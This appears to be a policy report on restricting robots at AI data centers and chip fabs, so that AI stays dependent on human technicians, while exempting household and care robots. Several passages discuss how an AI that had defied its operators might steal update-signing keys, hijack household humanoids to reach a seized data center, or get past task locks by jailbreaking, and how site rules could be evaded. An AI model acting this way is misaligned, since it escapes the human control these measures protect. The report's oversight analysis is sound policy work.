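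Simpler machines would be easier to repair. A robot vacuum has a handful of motors, and owners can themselves replace the brushes, filters and often the wheels. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and when it breaks, all its chores stop at once. It can also fall on someone. IFR lists safety standards, the high cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case among the reasons humanoids haven't spread further.

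Homes differ so much that even simple chores are hard to automate with fixed equipment. Cups are kept in different places in different kitchens, and people move the furniture. The strongest reason to want a humanoid at home is that it could adapt to the rooms and objects already there. It is much less clear whether today's humanoids can do this without a person controlling them.

### What humanoids have done so far

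NEO, the best-known household humanoid, still needs a lot of human help. In November, *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (Dolejš, 2026) reported that it could do only basic chores on its own, and that a person guides it through the rest by arrangement with the owner. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (Computerra, 2026) described it as controlled by an operator in a virtual reality headset.

In October 2025, *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern tested NEO and saw it do nothing autonomously. With an operator in control, it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The hardware has since improved. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands that can sense touch and control their force, but concludes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

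No company appears to have published the share of household work that its robots do without an operator. Promotional videos provide little evidence of it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from humanoid makers and found that three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. Five had no such statement, one had a statement covering only some parts, and Token Runner could not check the last. None disclosed when a person was steering. Official statistics may not show the share either, because IFR's *Definition Service Robots 2026* classes a remotely operated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

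Some research robots, such as the Unitree humanoid in the HomeBody kitchen experiment, have already done more on their own. But that experiment covered only a few tasks, and a household would want a robot to work every day without a researcher nearby.

In care facilities, companies are mostly giving humanoids chores that don't involve touching residents. In a trial at a hospital in Nagoya, a wheeled humanoid called D1 carried dishes on a tray (Udinmwen, 2026, *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*). A delivery cart with shelves could do that job too, if someone loaded and unloaded it.

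The Japanese startup Donut Robotics and Charm Care, which runs homes for the elderly, have been experimenting with humanoids since July 2026. Charm Care is investing ¥300 million in the startup, according to APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a company press release. This suggests that a care operator takes humanoids seriously, but the companies have not yet published results from the experiments.

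Another startup, Enactic, is developing a humanoid called Ena to do laundry, clean rooms and watch over care home residents at night. In an October test at the company's laboratory, Ena's arms took clothes out of a laundry bag and folded them one at a time. An operator can also control the arms remotely and feel the forces they encounter. Enactic is still training the robot to deal with the doors and ramps in care homes and plans to start selling it in 2028, Sankei Shimbun reported.

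서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*, describes a robot in Japan that shakes out a T-shirt and spreads it on the floor. Its developers want it to take over work that doesn't require care staff. Like Enactic, they are leaving bathing and lifting to people, at least for now.

### What users would lose under a narrow exemption

Farms would lose the least. They could keep buying robots for milking and weeding, and better fruit pickers would probably also be special-purpose machines. The main loss would be possible future help with odd jobs, which would matter most on small farms where one person does a bit of everything.

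Care homes would lose almost nothing today without humanoids, which are still in trials there. The loss could become significant after 2028 if Ena or a similar robot works well. Sankei Shimbun cites an estimate that laundry, cleaning, night watch and similar side tasks make up about 30% of the work at care sites. If humanoids did half of these tasks, staff could spend 85% of their time on direct care instead of 70%.

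Special-purpose robots could provide some of that gain. Bed sensors already reduce the need for night rounds, robots can clean corridors, and carts can carry meals and linen. Folding laundry and tidying rooms would be the hardest tasks to automate without a general-purpose robot. Care homes could send their laundry to a central plant with large folding machines, as some already do.

Ordinary households would give up the prospect of a robot that does most of their chores. Many people would lose only convenience, but an elderly person living alone might have to move into care sooner. How much households lose depends heavily on how long the restraint lasts. Hudson Institute cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that humanoid use will rise sharply in the mid-2030s, with homes possibly taking longer than businesses. If that is right, households would lose little from a restraint that ended in 2030,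 but could lose years of useful help from one that lasted until 2040.

People with severe disabilities have the most to lose, and they can benefit from a robot long before it is autonomous. Henry Evans, an American who is paralyzed and cannot speak, has used a robot called Stretch at home for everyday tasks such as scratching an itch. In one study, he controlled it with head movements for seven days. Stretch isn't a humanoid, since it has wheels and a single arm, but it can do more than one kind of task. Steering the robot himself gives Evans some independence, so requiring a person to steer it is no drawback here.

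A narrow exemption would need to cover these users. It could include wheelchair-mounted arms, which can do many tasks but can't move around on their own. Even these arms aren't completely separate from the AI supply chain, because Kinova, which makes one for wheelchairs, also makes an arm that Meta is testing on its servers.

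## What could a rule attach to?

A targeted restraint can't work just by listing robots, because companies such as Kinova sell arms for both exempt and restricted work. A government could instead regulate what a robot can do, where it works, who buys it or what its software allows. Some of these would be *end-use rules*, which depend on what people use a product for rather than on what it is. A *site rule* binds the operator of a listed facility, whatever machines it buys.

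| What the rule attaches to | Who has to comply | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Product class | Makers and importers | Whether a model fits the legal definition |
| Capability | Makers and importers | Test results for payload, speed, dexterity or computing power |
| Site | Operators of listed facilities | Machines on the floor, staff rosters and repair records |
| Buyer | Sellers and buyers | Sales records, buyers' declarations and resales |
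| Software | Makers and anyone else who issues updates | Locks on sample robots, update servers and signing keys |

An invented case shows how the five designs differ. A contractor buys ten home humanoids for $20,000 each and uses them at night to swap network cables in a hall full of AI servers. Their software is good enough for this in the example, though not yet in reality. Each humanoid takes five minutes per cable, works seven hours of an eight-hour shift and charges for the other hour. Together they swap 840 cables a night, about as many as five technicians who take three minutes per cable.

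### The product class

A rule on a class of robots, such as humanoids, is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check each model once, before anyone buys it. But the class is hard to define. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the work of a study group at IEEE, an engineering association. The group had data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, and it considered whether a humanoid needs two legs, two arms or a head. It concluded that any precise definition would be too narrow, and that one covering every robot with some humanlike feature would be too broad to be useful. It declined to define the word and instead recommended classifying all robots by their physical abilities, behavior and application.

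In the server-hall case, a ban on "industrial humanoids" would not stop the contractor, who bought robots that their maker sells for homes. A ban on all humanoids would keep them from the contractor, but also from every care home and household. Even then, the contractor could buy arms on wheeled bases that only swap cables. A rule aimed at humanoids would not cover these special-purpose robots, and the hall would need just as few technicians.

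### How safety law sorts robots by intended use

Safety rules already separate industrial robots from household ones, and a government might hope to use the same distinction. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards, which are voluntary, though makers often follow them to show that they comply with the law. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its second part, on complete robot installations, excludes household products, healthcare, and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). The first part doesn't apply to non-industrial robots either, although ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that its safety principles can be useful for them. ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO is about to replace the 2014 edition of that standard, and the final draft still excludes industrial and medical uses.

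Humanoids fit badly into this scheme. In proposing a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, while ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial workplaces. The new standard would cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, including those on two legs. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so it should be ready around mid-2028.

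The draft of this standard covers robots only in industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where public access is restricted or excluded. A server hall would count as industrial, but a care home's visiting room would not. The same humanoid could therefore come under a different standard when it moves from one room to another. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control, so a humanoid that someone steers remotely might not be covered in either place.

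In the European Union, the manufacturer decides a robot's intended use. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It defines intended use as use in line with the instructions, which the manufacturer writes. If 1X added cabling to NEO's instructions, cabling would become an intended use. 1X would have to assess and reduce the risks of that work, but it wouldn't need permission to put NEO in a new line of business.

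The maker must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse," meaning uses outside the instructions that result from readily predictable human behavior. That might well include a contractor taking household robots to a server hall. But the maker's duty is to prevent injuries, and ten robots in an empty hall at night endanger hardly anyone. Loading cabling software onto them might not count as a "substantial modification," because a change qualifies only if it creates or increases a danger that calls for new protective measures.

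Robot makers distinguish household robots from industrial ones for their own reasons. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) warned that its four-legged robot was not intended for use in homes or near children, whereas 1X designed NEO for homes and then offered it to industry. Safety law gives both companies a reason to describe their robots accurately, but a regulator can't tell from either description whether AI could use the robot to replace its human technicians.

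A law that sorts products by intended use also needs a default for products with two uses. Belgium has one for recycling electrical appliances. Recupel's *Household and professional appliances. What’s the difference?* explains that since 2022 an appliance has counted as household unless someone can prove it is exclusively for professional use, so a laptop counts as household. The same default would exempt every NEO, while the opposite default would restrict them all, including those in care homes.

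### Capability limits

A government could instead let anyone buy a robot that stays below certain limits on strength, speed, dexterity or computing power. Inspectors could measure these in a laboratory without knowing what the robot is for. This would work if industrial jobs required more capable robots than exempt jobs do, but cabling often requires less capable ones.

Strength is the clearest example. A payload limit would hurt care homes before it hurt the contractor, because care work can require far more strength than work in a server hall. A robot that lifts a resident out of bed may have to support 60 kilograms or more, while a network cable weighs less than a dinner plate and a disk drive weighs less than a full bottle of milk. A robot too weak for the server hall would also be useless in a kitchen.

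A speed limit wouldn't help much. If it doubled the time per cable, the contractor could buy ten more robots for another $200,000. Speed limits make more sense for preventing injuries, because a slow robot does less damage when it bumps into someone.

Dexterity looks more promising. Prather and Keller include a sample scale that rates a robot's ability to handle objects by its arms and their degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways each arm can move. Level 1 is a single arm with fewer than three degrees of freedom, such as a simple lifting attachment. A typical industrial arm is at level 2. Level 4, the top level, is for robots with several arms that are more flexible and can reach into the same space, so it would include NEO. The scale is meant for writing standards, but a regulator could also use it to set a limit.

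A limit at level 1 would exempt ordinary robot vacuums and lawn mowers but restrict wheelchair-mounted arms, and probably the Roborock vacuum that picks up socks with a small five-jointed arm. A limit at level 3 would exempt all of these and restrict humanoids, but it would also permit the single arms that Meta uses to restart servers and reseat parts. The scale also doesn't measure precision. A rule could add a precision limit, but a robot too imprecise to plug in a network cable would also struggle to button a shirt.

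Limits on onboard computing are easy to evade if the robot has a fast connection. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, according to The Robot Report, so a computer elsewhere could do much of its planning. In the contractor's case, the robots would be next to some of the most powerful computers in the world. A computing limit would also need a limit on wireless connections, and a home robot under both limits could do much less for its owner.

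### The site

A site rule would make the operator of the server hall responsible for every robot inside, including contractors' robots. It could take three forms. A license would require the operator to list its machines and their jobs, and to get approval before adding more. This would let a fab keep its wafer carriers while a regulator decided about maintenance robots. A ban on unattended operation would require qualified people to be present whenever the site runs. A minimum staff rule would set how many people must work there, or what share of repairs they must do by hand.

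The contractor would have trouble hiding from any of these. Data centers control and record who comes in, and ten humanoids would be easy to notice at a loading dock. Swapping 840 cables takes people about 42 hours of work, so an inspector who found 840 entries in the night's repair log and only one security guard on the roster would know that robots had done the job. The operator would also have little to gain from hiding them. The robots save it the wages of about five technicians, while losing its license for even a day would probably cost a large AI data center more than those technicians earn in a year.

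A site rule is weak because an operator can follow it without preserving any real dependence on people. A guard might be enough to satisfy a ban on unattended operation. A minimum staff rule could leave technicians watching robots work and slowly forgetting how to do the repairs themselves. Licensing can also become less effective over time, because each new machine replaces only a few people and the operator can always show that it saves money. After a regulator had approved 20 such requests, the site might no longer need anyone.

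A rule about who does the repairs would be better than a rule about who is in the building. For example, it could require people to do 80% of hands-on repair work, measured in hours, and inspectors could check the repair log against entry records and camera footage. Inspectors could also turn off the robots for a day to see whether the staff can cope.

But such a drill would only show that people can manage without robots, while the safeguard depends on robots being unable to manage without people. Inspectors could test that directly by sending everyone home and timing how long the site kept running. That test would give the AI the practice at running a site without people that a targeted restraint is meant to deny it, so inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence.

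A site rule also needs to cover data centers designed to run without repairs. Microsoft's sealed underwater servers ran for two years without robots or technicians. A ban on unattended operation would have prohibited this, even though a license that dealt only with robots would have allowed it.

### The buyer

Under this design, anyone could buy a humanoid after declaring what it was for and promising not to use it at a restricted site. The seller would check the declaration and record the robot's serial number. The promise would pass to anyone who bought the robot secondhand.

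Robot makers already have some contract terms that a rule could build on. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* let the company cancel a preorder for any reason and require buyers to accept separate terms of sale. Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* forbid customers from reselling or leasing its robots until the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment in the United States, has authorized them. Hello Robot makes Stretch, the robot that Henry Evans uses at home, so resale conditions can apply to assistive robots as well as industrial ones.

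A contract is a weak deterrent unless the law adds a penalty. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) prohibit operating the robot outside its intended uses, and the customer loses the warranty on any resulting defect. The contractor in the server hall might accept that loss on ten robots that do the work of five people. A lease could be a stronger deterrent than a sale if it let the maker take back a misused robot, so NEO's monthly subscription might give 1X more control than a sale would.

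The seller's main difficulty is telling the contractor from an ordinary customer. A care home, or a company that cleans both homes and offices, could have a legitimate use for ten humanoids. If sellers asked questions about any order of more than two, the contractor could have five employees buy two each. Robots will also be resold for years by private sellers who have never heard of the rule.

Drone rules in Europe have a similar weakness. *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that national aviation authorities often rely on pilots' own declarations that their flights pose little danger to people nearby. The United States requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. Requiring the same of humanoids would help an inspector trace the ten robots to their buyer, but it would also reveal the location of robots in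 people's homes.

### The software

The maker could also build locks into the robot that stop it from doing restricted work or operating at a restricted site. The owner would get a robot that does housework and little else. Only this design could stop the contractor's robots once they had entered the hall unnoticed.

Every software lock depends on *signed updates*, which stop owners and intruders from replacing the software. The maker runs each new version through a function that turns it into a short code, then uses a secret key to produce a signature from that code. The robot stores a matching public key in a chip that its owner can't rewrite. Before running the software, the robot recalculates the code and uses the public key to check it against the signature. Changing a single character in the software changes the code, so the check fails and the robot won't start.

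A lock on skills would work best if each skill were a separate program, as in the HomeBody experiment, because a maker could then leave cabling out. Robot foundation models are harder to restrict because one model handles every task and takes instructions in plain language. The instruction "pull out the blue cord and push it into the next socket" could refer to a lamp or a server. The maker could add a second model that checks the camera images and blocks the task if they show server racks. But Perlo and colleagues report that robots inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, so people can sometimes jailbreak them, getting past their restrictions with cleverly worded instructions.

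A location lock can work without identifying the robot's task. Satellite positioning often works badly inside large buildings, but a robot can also estimate its location from cell towers, nearby Wi-Fi networks and its own map of the rooms. The lock could block a list of restricted sites or, more strictly, allow only the address where the owner registered the robot. The stricter version would stop the contractor unless the contractor had registered the data center as a home. It would also inconvenience families that move and care companies that share robots among buildings.

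If each robot wrongly locked itself once every ten years, a million robots would have about 270 lockouts a day. Most would be inconvenient, but some would leave a disabled person without help.

Europe's Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring some of this. Robots that learn and work with some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space." Machinery must also keep evidence of changes to its software. But the maker defines the task and the space with safety in mind, and the five-year log of interventions and safety software versions may be used only to show that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. An inspector would need new legal powers to read this log to enforce a targeted restraint.

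A determined owner could remove the robot's computer and connect a different one to its motors. That takes skill and might not be worth the trouble for ten robots. But once somebody published replacement software online, the next contractor would need much less skill.

The signing key is a more serious problem, because an AI that stole it, or took over the computers that issue updates, could unlock every robot the maker had sold. Software locks are therefore better at stopping contractors than at stopping an AI that has already defied its operators, which is the situation a targeted restraint is meant to prepare for.

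### RAND's case for restricting robots in homes

The RAND paper is mainly about hijacked robots, so its argument covers the household humanoids that a targeted restraint would exempt. Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a security flaw shared by many robots to take them over all at once. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

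The paper describes harms ranging from a hijacked home robot that threatens one person to a coordinated attack on a country. In one scenario, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while hijacked vehicles keep emergency services away. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping. The paper adds that the danger would grow if Chinese companies dominated the robot supply, because China could use the robots for spying or sabotage.

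RAND's solution has three layers: safe design, strong security, and laws that include liability, standards and some bans. RAND prefers specialized robots because a hacked robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. It borrows a principle from cybersecurity called least functionality, under which a robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and its maker should have to justify anything more.

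The paper lists example policies, which it presents as options that would need careful study:

- **Control software:** Keep AGI out of the systems that control mobile robots, and don't let it write or download such systems without human authorization.
- **Communications:** Block wireless signals except from authorized controllers, and install updates only by wire, at authorized charging stations. Give authorized people an encrypted connection through which they can take over.
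- **Body:** Limit speed, range of motion and force for some jobs. An elder-care robot, for example, might have a weaker grip so that it can't pinch anyone.
- **Surroundings:** Fit robots with receivers that obey keep-away and shutdown signals, and with beacons that announce where they are and whether they are working properly.

Some of these would help against the contractor. If the server hall had a transmitter that broadcast a keep-away signal, the ten humanoids would stop at the door. But the hall's operator might be paying for the night work, and could switch the transmitter off. A site rule would have to require the operator to keep it on.

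RAND also suggests a possible ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. This is the closest it comes to a ban on unattended operation. The ban is meant to prevent accidents and attacks, so it probably wouldn't cover a server hall.

The hijacking and dependence arguments lead to different priorities, as four examples show.

| Robot and place | Danger if someone hijacks it | Effect on AI's dependence on people |
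|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum in a home | Small | None |
| Humanoid in a home | Large, especially if there are millions | Indirect, through redeployment and spillover |
| Cable-swapping arm in a server hall | Fairly small | Large |
| Humanoid in a server hall | Large | Large |

The two arguments conflict over the middle rows. A specialized arm that can only swap cables is the kind of design RAND prefers, but it replaces technicians as effectively as a humanoid does. A humanoid that folds laundry replaces nobody AI depends on, but it could injure people in the home. A government that only followed RAND's preference for specialized robots could make server halls safer from hijacking while removing the people AI depends on.

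The disagreement over household robots is smaller than it first looks. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think broad bans are neither desirable nor feasible in most cases. Household humanoids would mainly need better security, such as wired updates and a reliable way to shut them down. A targeted restraint could include those rules and still exempt household robots, because the rules limit how someone can take over a robot, not which chores it does. The principle of least functionality fits homes less well, because a household that wants one machine for 14 different chores can justify nearly every ability a humanoid has.

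The paper acknowledges problems with its own proposals, including that companies can design robots that meet the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, and that inspections may not keep up with the number of robots. It also warns that there are few, if any, ways to restrict a combination of abilities everywhere without economic costs, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. These costs are a bigger problem for the capability design than for a site rule, which affects fewer buyers, though a fab that has to do without maintenance robots still bears a cost.

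### Does a site rule make the exemption unnecessary?

The number of things to inspect strongly favors a site rule. The world has somewhat more than 1,000 very large data centers, and only some run mainly AI. Suppose a list includes 1,200 data centers with their on-site power plants, 100 chip plants and 150 factories that make humanoids, or 1,450 sites in all. If each site had four inspections a year and each inspection took one person five working days, the job would need about 145 full-time inspectors.

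Tracking robots would take more people as sales grew. Zhou's estimate of 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 already amounts to 14 for every site on this list. With a million in use, there would be almost 700 per site. An inspector who checked four robots a day would check 800 a year, so checking all million annually would require 1,250 inspectors. Many of the robots would be in private homes, which inspectors usually can't enter without permission or a warrant. Software could check robots remotely, but then the government would rely on the same connection that an intruder would attack.

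A site rule wouldn't need a legal category of exempt robots. Nobody would have to decide whether a NEO is a household product or how its owner intends to use it. A nursing home could buy any humanoid because no nursing home is on the list of covered sites. The rule would avoid most of the definitional problems of the product class, capability and buyer designs, but people would still argue over which sites to include and which jobs people must keep doing there.

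A site rule would also fit more easily with European law. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, member countries can't block the sale of compliant machinery on grounds the regulation already covers, chiefly health and safety. A rule about who may repair AI servers has a different aim and doesn't restrict robot sales, although other European trade rules might still apply.

The exemption would still matter in robot factories, where limits on automation would make care robots more expensive. A government that subsidized buyers of care robots would have to identify them, but it could do so after the sale, by reimbursing care providers. A mistaken reimbursement would waste some money but wouldn't let a robot into a fab.

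A site rule would do nothing about spillover and would offer little protection in an emergency. If an AI had already taken over a data center, it could try to bring in hijacked humanoids from nearby houses, and no license or inspector would stop them. Signed updates and physical off switches might stop them, so the risk of hijacking, which RAND raises, is the strongest reason to add rules for household robots.

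## Have rules that sort products by use worked?

Governments often allow a product for one use and tax or restrict it for another, with mixed results. Dyed diesel is the clearest success, because an inspector can tell within minutes whether a truck is burning untaxed farm fuel. An export rule that was less strict for gaming chips was easier to evade, and the maker of most American drones chose to remove their location locks. The closest existing rule to a targeted restraint is a new American restriction on foreign robots, but it treats household robots and factory arms in almost the opposite way from how a targeted restraint would.

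### The American restriction on foreign robots

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made mobile ground robots to its Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers a national security risk. The new entry calls these robots "advanced robotic devices." Companies need FCC authorization to import or sell most electronic products in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. A group of agencies convened by the White House, rather than the FCC, judged the danger of the robots. The group sent the FCC its decision on July 27, and the law then required the FCC to update the list (FCC, 2026).

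The definition depends on what a robot can do, and the law firm memo Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* (2026) sets out its four tests. The listing covers a mobile machine that:

- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands, its own sensors or both;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kilograms), including any docking station;
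- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection.

A humanoid and a typical robot vacuum both pass all four tests. Home Wi-Fi is many times faster than 200 kilobits per second, and some machines meet the weight test only when the dock is counted.

The definition leaves out six groups of machines. The two most important here are fixed robots for industrial or medical use and regulated medical devices, including powered wheelchairs. The others are cars, rail vehicles, aircraft and underwater vehicles, some of which have rules of their own.

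Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot doesn't count as "foreign-produced" if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its parts. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) adds that commercial off-the-shelf products don't have to pass the parts test. If that exception applies to NEO, which 1X builds in California, the listing wouldn't cover it, wherever its motors come from. An American company that builds its robots in Asia would need an exemption.

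The government justified the listing by citing dependence on foreign supply and the danger of hacking. Its evidence included a flaw that let an attacker take over certain humanoids and spread the attack to others nearby, and another that exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots. RAND has similar worries about hijacking. The listing also promotes domestic production, because a company seeking an exemption must submit a plan for making robots in the United States, with dates, investments and hiring figures. Squire Patton Boggs quotes a Reuters report that the restrictions on robots and power inverters were partly meant to protect America's AI buildout. A targeted restraint would instead restrict robots so that the buildout stays dependent on people.

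The table compares how the two rules would treat some of the same machines, assuming that the restraint exempts humanoids in care homes.

| Machine | FCC listing | Targeted restraint |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign-made robot vacuum or mower | Barred without an exemption | Unrestricted |
| New foreign-made humanoid for a care home | Barred without an exemption | Unrestricted |
| Powered wheelchair | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
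| Fixed arm in a robot factory | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| American-made humanoid in a chip fab | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| New foreign-made humanoid in a chip fab | Barred without an exemption | Restricted |

The two rules give the same result only for the wheelchair and the foreign humanoid in the fab. Sidley describes consumer robots as intended targets of the listing. Morrison Foerster expects arms bolted to a factory floor to fall outside it, though it warns that nominally fixed robots that can be moved will need careful analysis. Meta's arm on a rolling platform, which reseats parts in servers, could be one of these.

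So far the listing has had little effect on robots already on sale. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), it applies only to new models, so shops can keep selling older ones and owners can keep using them. Their makers can also release most software updates until at least January 2029. Roborock launched a new flagship vacuum in the United States after the listing, presumably because the FCC had authorized that model earlier. The effect on households will grow as the authorized models go out of date.

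### Who has received exemptions

Only the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, can exempt a foreign robot. The first exemptions, on September 9, went to four robotic lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, as Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reported. By the end of October, the list had grown to 13 manufacturers. According to Schock (2026), in *US-Saugroboter-Bann*, the only one that makes robot vacuums was Matic, an American startup. Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs, three of the biggest brands, were not on the list. Even lawn mowers, which a targeted restraint would have little reason to cover, needed the department's clearance.

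The chipmaker Intel got relief much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots* reported in October that Intel's fabs use foreign-made automated guided vehicles, wheeled carts that carry wafers and supplies between machines. Intel wasn't sure the listing covered its carts but asked for a waiver on October 16 as a precaution. It told the FCC that it had used such vehicles for more than 20 years, had found no proven American alternative and would need years to replace them, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026).

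The FCC agreed six days later to let Intel keep using, repairing and modifying the carts for a year. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reported that the agency wanted to avoid disrupting chipmaking services to Intel's customers. It was the first time the FCC had allowed hardware changes to a robot authorized before the listing, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

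Every fab under a targeted restraint could make Intel's argument, often correctly, because the restraint applies to places where an interruption does harm. The carts are a fairly easy case, since they are old technology that fabs can't do without. A government would do better to decide in advance that wafer carriers are allowed and new maintenance robots are not. Otherwise it would have to decide within days, with a chipmaker warning of shortages.

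The FCC has also had to narrow its lists after publishing them. It listed all foreign-made drones in December 2025, exempted some groups of drones about two weeks later, and eventually exempted toys. The robot listing shows that a government can use an existing agency and law to restrict a whole class of robots very quickly, but deciding which machines it meant to restrict takes longer.

### Gaming chips in AI servers

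The FCC sorts robots mainly by their physical form and where they are made. American export controls on chips came closer to sorting by use. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China, but it was more lenient toward chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

The rule scored chips by their *total processing performance*, which is roughly how many trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data center chip could need a license with a score as low as 1,600, depending on how densely it packed its computing power, while a gaming chip needed no license below 4,800. Above that, a seller could still use an exception to the license requirement if it notified the government in advance and gave officials a chance to object.

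Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 5,300. By the end of the year Nvidia had announced the RTX 4090 D for China. It had 11% fewer processing cores, a score of about 4,700, just under the limit, and the same official price. The exemption was meant to spare gamers, and those in China therefore lost very little.

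A chip that draws game graphics is also good at running AI, because both jobs mostly involve doing many simple calculations at once. Three RTX 4090s have about the same combined score as one H100, the data center chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023. At American launch prices, the three cards cost about $4,800, while an H100 cost roughly $30,000.

Gaming cards are awkward to use in a data center. The RTX 4090 is too thick to fit many into one server, has less than a third of the H100's memory, and lacks the fast connections that let data center chips work together. Chinese workshops made the cards thinner by moving the chips onto new boards with a different fan, and later versions had double the original memory. The connections were still slow, so the rebuilt cards suited smaller models better than the largest ones.

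Contracts didn't stop this kind of use either. Since 2017, the license for Nvidia's gaming software has prohibited most use in data centers. The workshops and their customers were unlikely to care, and Nvidia couldn't see inside their servers.

Nvidia also tried a technical lock in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't get them. It designed the RTX 3060 to recognize the calculations for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and run them at half speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its software that removed the limit. The limits on later cards lasted longer, but by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had released software that unlocked them completely. A robot maker could build in a similar lock on skills, but Nvidia's task was easier because its lock had to recognize only one well-known calculation.

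Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of gaming cards in Chinese AI servers. Estimates of ordinary chip smuggling show how hard such a count would be. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024.

### Dyed diesel

The United States taxes diesel for trucks but not for tractors, although they burn the same fuel. The federal tax is 24.4 cents a gallon, and states add their own. Before 1993, sellers could claim that a load was for farms or home heating, then sell it to truckers and keep the tax. To catch them, auditors had to follow paper records through a chain of companies, some of which were set up to close before the tax was due.

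The government then required red dye in untaxed diesel. An inspector can now draw a little fuel from a truck's tank and check its color. The penalty for using dyed fuel on the road is $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is higher, and it rises for repeat offenders.

There is good evidence that this worked. *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2008) compared fuel sales before and after the change. Sales of taxed diesel rose by 26%, while sales of heating oil, which is nearly the same product and untaxed, fell by a similar amount. Driving and heating had not suddenly changed, so much of the fuel sold as heating oil must have been going into trucks. The change was bigger in states with higher taxes, where cheating had saved more money.

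The dye may not have been the only cause, because the government also moved tax collection up to the fuel terminals at about the same time, which left far fewer companies to watch. But the dye let the government check end users cheaply, which moving tax collection would not have done.

The penalty deters people because it is much larger than the tax they would save. A trucker who fills a 150-gallon tank with dyed fuel saves $36.60 in federal tax and risks a $1,500 penalty, so cheating pays only if inspectors catch fewer than about one tank in 41. Evading state tax adds to the savings, but the dye leaves traces in the tank after the driver goes back to legal fuel, so one inspection can expose an earlier offense.

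Criminals removed the dye where the tax was higher. In 2025 Britain charged 52.95 pence in duty on a liter of ordinary diesel and 10.18 pence on the red diesel that farmers use. Gangs in Northern Ireland and along the border with the Irish Republic have used acids or absorbent clay to take out the dye, then sold the fuel at filling stations. In 2015 Britain and Ireland added a chemical marker that is much harder to remove. Inspectors need special equipment to detect it, unlike the dye, so inspections became a little more expensive.

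Governments can also change which uses are exempt without changing the product. In 2022 Britain barred construction and most other industries from using red diesel, a cheap dyed fuel, but let farmers keep using it. The dye stayed the same, and inspectors only had to learn which vehicles could still use the fuel.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

Advanced machine tools cut metal into complicated shapes with great precision. A factory can use the same machine to make car parts, jet engine blades or missile parts, so governments often require a license to export one. The license names the buyer and the location, but a machine can last for decades and change hands many times.

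A scandal in the 1980s showed why governments worry about this. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for making submarine propellers. Its export papers described them as much simpler machines, so inspectors who relied on the paperwork had no reason to object.

Some manufacturers, including the Japanese companies DMG Mori and Mazak, now fit certain machines with a sensor that detects when somebody moves them. The machine won't start again until the manufacturer has checked its new location and provided a code. An honest owner who rearranges the factory also has to call the manufacturer, and secondhand buyers have sometimes been unable to switch on the machines they bought.

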